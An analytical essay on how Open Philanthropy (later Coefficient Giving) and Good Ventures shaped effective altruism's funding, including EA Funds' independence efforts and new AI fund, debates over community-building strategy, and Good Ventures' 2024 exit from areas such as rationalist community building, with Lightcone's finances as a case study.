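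One person who had worked at charities inside and outside effective altruism found the movement's attitude to funders extremely unusual. Effective altruists tended to defer to funders, while charities elsewhere treated even thoughtful ones as useful outsiders whose views on the work counted for fairly little. If that is right, Open Philanthropy had more influence than a foundation of the same size would have had in another field.

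### EA Funds and the attempt to separate

EA Funds, which gave out more than $35 million in 2022, was an obvious place to apply if Open Philanthropy turned a project down. But two of its four funds had close ties to the Capacity Building team. Asya Bergal became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Max Daniel, who had chaired the Infrastructure Fund since mid-2021, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Zabel supervised both there. As a trustee of Effective Ventures, she also met regularly with Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds. Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year.

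After the Future Fund closed, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds both wanted a grantmaker that was visibly independent. Open Philanthropy's staff proposed some steps, and Parikh announced the changes on August 2, 2023. He hoped they would bring more points of view into grantmaking, let EA Funds support work that Open Philanthropy considered less promising, and make smaller projects less reliant on one funder. Another aim was to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Critics have more to lose if the people they criticize also help run another funder they might apply to.

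Both chairs agreed to step down, and Parikh said EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy. A trustee from outside Open Philanthropy would replace Zabel at the regular meetings. One reader noticed that the new policy still allowed Open Philanthropy's staff to be ordinary fund managers. Many other managers had indirect ties to Open Philanthropy. In 2021, most of them worked at organizations that got more than 70% of their budgets from it.

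Open Philanthropy also switched from a fixed grant to a match, offering $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million for each fund. Gifts from very large donors didn't count toward the match, and the funds had to keep working broadly as before. Zabel said the match was meant to increase the influence of people outside Open Philanthropy who had judged the funds for themselves, and that donors should not read it as a strong endorsement. The matching money would probably otherwise have gone to other longtermist grants, so someone who gave $1,000 was deciding where $3,000 went.

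By December 21, the Long-Term Future Fund had reached the limit:

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Amount it could use each month | $1 million | $800,000 |
| Donations needed to earn the match | $1.75 million | $650,000 |
| Match from Open Philanthropy | $3.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Total | $5.25 million | $1.95 million |

The donations in the table are calculated from the size of the match. The Infrastructure Fund still had until the end of January to reach the limit, but EA Funds did not expect it to.

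In under five months, the Long-Term Future Fund had raised slightly more than the $1 million a month that Parikh thought it could use well. The Infrastructure Fund, which supported effective altruism groups and similar projects, had raised about half of what it could use. Independent donors were much more willing to fund work on catastrophic risks than the movement's infrastructure, even when Open Philanthropy tripled their donations. Without Open Philanthropy, broad community building would probably have lost more than AI safety would have.

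The match did little to make either fund financially independent of Open Philanthropy, which supplied two-thirds of the matched money. That was a larger share than it had given the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022. But other donors now decided how much of the matched money each fund received.

One longtime donor had come to see the two funds as a "slush fund" through which Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures paid their friends. The donor later acknowledged that this view might be outdated or unfair, and hoped the separation would lead to better grants. Another reader asked how EA Funds would bring in more varied views. Parikh did not intend to oppose Open Philanthropy's views deliberately, but expected to decide differently on some similar grants.

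### A new fund for AI

In 2026 EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has its own full-time team and mostly supports technical AI safety and AI governance. It won't fund work on pandemics or nuclear war unless AI is involved, so its scope is narrower than that of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk funding as a whole.

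The fund's head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation and ran a group of donors who support effective altruist organizations. The team accepts applications at any time from anyone starting something new, and expects most grants to be under $150,000, an amount that many large funders find too small to be worth assessing. Large funders often decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it. The team hopes to find projects that no funder thought to request. If it succeeds, people will be able to try ideas that Coefficient Giving has overlooked.

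The fund is a modest counterweight so far. It started with about $1 million, and EA Funds did not say who provided the money. Kairos alone will receive about 25 times as much each year from Coefficient Giving. EA Funds has also merged back into CEA, another of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees.

Still, EA Funds made the same move toward AI for its own reasons, after three years of trying to be visibly independent. Its team thinks that people who become rich from AI will soon give far more to the field, and that too few organizations are ready to use the money. This makes it harder to attribute the whole movement's turn toward AI to pressure from one funder.

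### Did organizers know what their funders wanted?

In August 2023, soon after the working group on causes published its report, Kaleem (2023) posted *An Elephant in the Community Building room*, asking funders to be more open about their goals. Kaleem worked on Effective Ventures' operations team and had done contract work for CEA. The post contrasts two views of what community building is for. "Global EA" spreads EA ideas as widely as possible, since anyone might use them to do more good. "Narrow EA" seeks a small number of people with unusual talent, wealth or influence and tries to persuade them to use it well.

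A funder who believes in the first idea might support groups in Nairobi and Delhi, while one who believes in the second might spend the same money at Harvard and Oxford. Kaleem suspected that Open Philanthropy and CEA had already chosen the narrow version without writing this down. Organizers had to guess, which wasted their time and upset people who wondered whether the movement had a place for them.

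Kaleem, who grew up in South Africa, used to believe in the global version but now thought the narrow one was probably right, partly because money was limited. Bringing someone from South Africa or India to a British or American conference often cost about four times as much as bringing a local, and Kaleem felt guilty about having been brought at that cost. The complaint was that the funders would not say what they were doing, and one can share it without disagreeing with their choice.

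Several readers defended the global version. One argued that culture affects which causes people think are most important, so members of a movement drawn from a few rich countries are likely to make the same mistakes. This reader also thought AI and biosecurity received so much money mainly because of the views of a few people at Open Philanthropy, and that a change of staff could alter this. Another reader suggested that short AI timelines favored narrow recruitment. A group in Nigeria could be an excellent investment if the country is a great power in 50 years, but not if the most important decisions come much sooner.

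In other discussions, people often replied that a funder may choose its own goals. The person running the EA Forum saw Open Philanthropy as a funder, not a collaborator, and saw nothing wrong with its goals differing from the community's. One critic accepted this but compared CEA to an imaginary Center for Medical Studies that is 80% funded by people interested in cardiology. The center hires cardiologists, encourages students to become cardiologists, and devotes one of its main conferences to the heart. The critic said the center is free to do all this but shouldn't claim to speak for medicine. This is a fair objection to the name, but it is less convincing as a description of CEA, which limited one conference to catastrophic risks for one year and kept the others broad.

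Another commenter described how the imbalance could sustain itself. The movement's main organizations receive catastrophic-risk money and give those risks more attention, so people who care about poverty or animals lose interest and leave. Global health funders then see little in the movement that serves their goals and decide not to fund it, which leaves the organizations even more dependent on catastrophic-risk money. Everyone could act reasonably at each step, but a funder looking only at the last one would conclude that the movement had never been much use for global health.

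Open Philanthropy also saw limits to its power. In a later discussion, someone writing from its side said it was very hard to hold the community accountable. Open Philanthropy could withhold money, but only after something had gone wrong, and doing so would badly damage its reputation among effective altruists. It could not have kept Sam Bankman-Fried off podcasts. It funded most of the movement's organizations but had no control over Bankman-Fried, the movement's richest member, whose actions affected everyone it funded.

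### Control or agreement?

One way to separate the funder's influence from grantees' own choices is to look for changes that grantees made before the money arrived or against the funder's wishes. 80,000 Hours is an example of the first. When a reader accused Open Philanthropy of propping up 80,000 Hours to serve longtermist aims, 80,000 Hours staff replied that they had been interested in longtermism for several years before their first grant from the funder. They also welcomed competitors with other priorities, and someone from Probably Good confirmed that 80,000 Hours had helped it get started. The early interest means Open Philanthropy didn't create 80,000 Hours' priorities, though it made the organization many times larger.

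Student organizers also moved toward AI before most of the money did. By the end of 2022, EA Cambridge and students at Harvard and MIT had built popular AI safety courses, while AI organizations received about 2% of the program's grants. Some organizers had come from effective altruism. Gabe Mukobi, who moderated the *Community building in effective altruism panel discussion* at a 2023 conference in Boston, had led Stanford's effective altruism group before leading its AI alignment group. These organizers may have noticed where funding was heading, but they were also reading the same arguments and watching the same progress in AI as the grantmakers.

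CEA is the best example of a grantee moving in the opposite direction from its funder. In 2024 it tried a conference on catastrophic risks, an idea that the four Open Philanthropy members of the 2023 working group had supported. It then returned to the ordinary format and committed itself to broad effective altruism, while the Capacity Building team was moving toward AI. The team still kept CEA among its largest grantees. Zach and Oscar planned "much more ambitious goals" for growth from 2027.

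CEA's choice shows that a grantee could disagree with the funder about strategy and keep its funding, but the disagreement was mild. Nobody in the working group had wanted to abandon broad outreach, and Robinson, who made the decision, had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Stronger evidence of independence would be a large grantee that rejected the funder's basic priorities and was still funded.

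There may be few such cases because a funder can change a community without changing anyone's mind. For example, if five of ten equally good student groups want to focus on AI and the other five on poverty, a funder that cares about AI might support only the first five. Three years later, those five might have offices and full-time organizers, while three of the poverty groups have closed. Five of the seven remaining groups would then favor AI, though none had changed its view.

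In this example, interviews with successful grantees would show only agreement, so a researcher would also have to interview groups that did not get money. Open Philanthropy reported rejecting 28 relevant applications in the first year of its 2021 outreach call, but it did not say what the applicants had wanted to do.

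## What changed when the main donor left some areas in 2024?

In June 2024 Good Ventures, which paid for most of the grants Open Philanthropy's staff recommended, announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not take on new causes in the near term. For the Capacity Building team, the best-documented effect was on work with the rationalist community, one of the five areas Claire Zabel had wanted to expand in 2022.

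Good Ventures still planned to increase its total giving. The areas it was leaving accounted for less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it wasn't leaving any whole program. It had expanded quickly for a couple of years, and its leaders no longer had the time and energy to engage with so many strategies. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and admitted it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

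### Which areas did it leave?

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Alexander Berger shared the news on the EA Forum on June 14 and apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it better. His only example was research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. Strictly speaking, Good Ventures was not leaving this area, because he described it as a new one that staff had hoped to explore.

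The rest has to be pieced together from sources of varying quality:

| Area | Who identified it |
|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger, in the announcement |
| Rationalist community building | Lightcone, and later Eli Rose |
| Insect welfare | Dustin Moskovitz, as an example of work he had less conviction about |
| Wild animals, other invertebrates, gene editing | a commenter, from unstated sources |
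| Right-of-center AI policy, macrostrategy | Open Philanthropy, when Good Ventures became more open to them in 2025 |

Macrostrategy is research on big-picture questions about humanity's future. One reader took the commenter's list to mean that Good Ventures was moving money from animals to AI. Another person replied that the farm animal budget was staying the same and that some of the areas Good Ventures was leaving were related to AI.

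The 5% figure was probably less than $30 million a year, judging by totals the funder published later. But a small part of a donor's budget can be most of a small field's income. For example, if a donor that gives away $500 million a year stops giving $5 million of it to a field, that is a 1% cut for the donor, but the field may lose nearly all its income.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Answering questions below Open Philanthropy's announcement, Moskovitz said that money had once felt almost infinite, and that he and his colleagues had wrongly assumed everything else was too. He said attention, energy and political influence were scarcer, and he thought AI safety deserved more of them for now. He had long thought about insect welfare but was not convinced that it should take effort away from chickens, cows and pigs. He preferred to leave it to someone who felt strongly about it.

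One commenter asked why research on digital minds would take more of the donor's attention than technical AI safety did. The donor seems to have counted the effort of defending a grant as well as the effort of choosing it. A controversial $200,000 grant can take more of a donor's time than a $20 million grant nobody objects to. He worried, for example, that work on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films.

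Moskovitz also said that many people in San Francisco blamed him for the rise of Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney. In 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant to a group that later supported Boudin, but the grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. He said a public statement helped only a little.

He was responding to a suggestion that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker and let it fund the strange ideas. He had once proposed this himself, but Open Philanthropy's team had convinced him that critics would hold him responsible anyway.

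Moskovitz objected when readers summarized his reasons as concern about public relations. He first agreed with a comment that reputation was a large part of the decision, but withdrew his agreement because he thought people had misunderstood it. He said he also felt responsible for what his money did, and was tired of discovering that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He chose to leave areas where he had little conviction and expected a lot of trouble.

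He would not explain particular decisions, because he thought every detail would give critics something else to attack. This may have saved him some arguments, but it left grantees and other donors guessing what he would fund.

### Was it a blacklist?

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought Good Ventures had misdescribed the change. Lightcone was no longer eligible for funding, even though it worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still wanted to fund. Based on an email he had received and what he had heard, he concluded that Good Ventures had drawn up a "blacklist" of methods, associations and conclusions rather than simply reducing its number of priorities.

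According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for a project that did almost any rationalist community building, even if that was only a fraction of its work. Suppose an organization spends $900,000 on an AI safety forum and $100,000 on rationalist meetups. A donor who has only lost interest in the meetups can still fund the forum, but under this rule the organization gets nothing from Good Ventures.

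Moskovitz largely accepted that the rule was broad. He said he had first tried to make narrower cuts, but could not tell from first impressions which grants he would regret. He could not get to know everyone in the community, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to rely on it. He objected to the rationalists' habit of judging an idea separately from the other opinions of the person who holds it, which he thought had brought people with fringe views into the community. Another commenter replied that LessWrong was no edgier than the EA Forum.

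"Blacklist" is therefore a fair word for what happened to Lightcone, if Lightcone's description of the rule is accurate. But Habryka was not neutral, since he had lost a funder and said he believed the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was bad for the world. He agreed that the announcement had not been a lie, though he thought it should have been clearer.

Habryka's larger worry was that people would stop exploring unpopular ideas if they could lose their funding for it. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, said he had not intended it, and promised to try to reduce it. They disagreed about whether the decision would also drive away other donors. Habryka thought strange ideas had attracted wealthy supporters such as Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. Moskovitz suspected a less strange movement could have attracted many more.

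### Would the staff have kept funding Lightcone?

The Capacity Building team had evidence in Lightcone's favor. Its published results from the 2020 career survey did not account for cost, but it had also made rough estimates that did, and Lightcone published them in its appeal. They show how much each organization spent for each "impact point", weighted by the expected value of respondents' careers:

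| Organization | Cost per point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a rationality camp run mostly by volunteers | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| CEA, including the EA Forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $273 |

By this measure, LessWrong was almost five times as cost-effective as CEA, which continued to receive tens of millions of dollars. The comparison is rough. Open Philanthropy had included organizations partly because their budgets were easy to find, and Lightcone removed one that had asked to be left out. It also uses averages from 2020, which don't show what another million dollars would achieve.

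Rose, who had worked on several of the grants to Lightcone, raised this last point in a comment on the appeal. He thought that LessWrong had been strongly positive for the team's goals and that many donors who shared Lightcone's approach could reasonably consider it one of their best options. But users write most of a forum's content, so extra money might make little difference. He guessed that the value of additional funding declined three to ten times as steeply as for many other grantees, though he called the number very made-up.

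He also said that Good Ventures left before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding, and that he was not sure what it would have decided. Good Ventures' exit can't explain the whole loss, because Open Philanthropy had already decided to stop funding part of Lightcone's work. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists $370,000 of that year's money as an "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects.

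Lightcone's case shows that a grant had to satisfy both the staff and the donor, so outsiders can't conclude that the team thought badly of a project just because it stopped funding it. Berger told grantees and readers that staff would now face a higher bar for any grant likely to take up Good Ventures' limited attention. Habryka predicted that staff would no longer be able to make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants. Berger accepted "non-trivial", but said that whether the change was "huge", as Habryka also claimed, was a matter of judgment.

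Cari Tuna has described a more trusting relationship. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, she said that she and Moskovitz invested in expert grantmakers and trusted their judgment. She gave the example of AI safety, which they began funding in 2015, years before she fully shared her colleagues' sense of urgency. Both accounts can be true, because the donors let their staff lead them into an unfamiliar field that became the center of the program but would not fund every area the staff favored.

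### How did Lightcone pay its bills?

Lightcone was already short of money. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone's budget shrank from about $8 million a year to $3 million, and it returned around half of what the Future Fund had given it. Tallinn and another funder gave it $1.7 million toward its settlement with the FTX estate. In exchange, Lightcone would receive only half of its future grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, until it had repaid $1.29 million this way.

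In late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million. It raised just over $2 million. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds' Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 helped to cover the rest. According to Lightcone's next appeal, in December 2025, donations that year came to about $3.1 million, which went to:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
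| Interest postponed from 2024 on its Berkeley campus, Lighthaven | $1 million |
| Lighthaven's running costs beyond its income | $0.4 million |

Lighthaven earned $3.2 million by renting space for conferences and courses. About $1.2 million of this came from MATS, one of the Capacity Building team's largest grantees, so some of Coefficient Giving's money was probably still reaching Lightcone as rent. However, MATS was about to move its summer program elsewhere.

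Lightcone kept operating, but its finances were insecure. When it launched the December appeal, it had less than a month of funding left and expected to close and sell Lighthaven if it could not raise $1.4 million. It also doubted that the Infrastructure Fund would help again, because the fund was joining CEA and its new leaders might worry more about reputation.

### What did Good Ventures change its mind about?

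According to an October 1, 2025 update to Berger's announcement, Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy and a few smaller areas such as macrostrategy. For the time being, it would judge everything except digital minds case by case. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because it was working with more donors and expected to find money for the best projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

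The update did not mention rationalist community building, insects or wild animals. Two months later, Lightcone said Coefficient Giving's staff still could not recommend grants to it.

### Does the new money make the program less dependent?

Berger had warned in June 2024 that relying so heavily on one donor was a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had always meant to advise other donors once it was giving away enough of Good Ventures' money, and the exits made it start sooner. Coefficient Giving's job notice for a *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships* dates its partnerships team to 2024 and mentions more than two dozen donors interested in catastrophic risks.

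Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient Giving had directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, at least twice as much as the year before. Treating these figures as exact gives a rough comparison:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $570 million | $800 million |
| Other donors | $100 million | $200 million |
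| Other donors' share | 15% | 20% |

Other donors doubled their giving, but their share rose by only about five percentage points because Good Ventures also gave much more. If Good Ventures had cut its 2025 giving by a quarter, the others would have had to double theirs again to make up the difference.

The totals also cover every cause, and Coefficient Giving lets its partners choose which funds to support, so a donation to prevent lead poisoning does not help pay for a student group or an AI safety course. Coefficient Giving did not say how much of the Capacity Building team's money came from new donors. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026, but does not divide them by donor either. The funder was preparing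 for much more philanthropic money from new sources, but could not predict how much would arrive or when.

Habryka doubted that new donors would bring independence if they gave through the same organization, because staff might still avoid recommending grants that could embarrass Moskovitz. He thought a very large new donor should hire some of the staff and start a separate organization. Another commenter was more optimistic, noting that many think tanks had begun with one funder and later earned their own reputations. Moskovitz said his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and that he would be happy to leave the board. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* still lists him as a board member.

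The new money could matter most in the areas Good Ventures won't fund, because those areas are often small. Moskovitz thought research on digital minds, for example, did not need a lot of money yet. Lightcone was asking for about $2 million to continue its existing work in 2026, roughly 1% of what other donors had given through Coefficient Giving the year before. Lightcone said it still relied mainly on individuals who gave to it directly.
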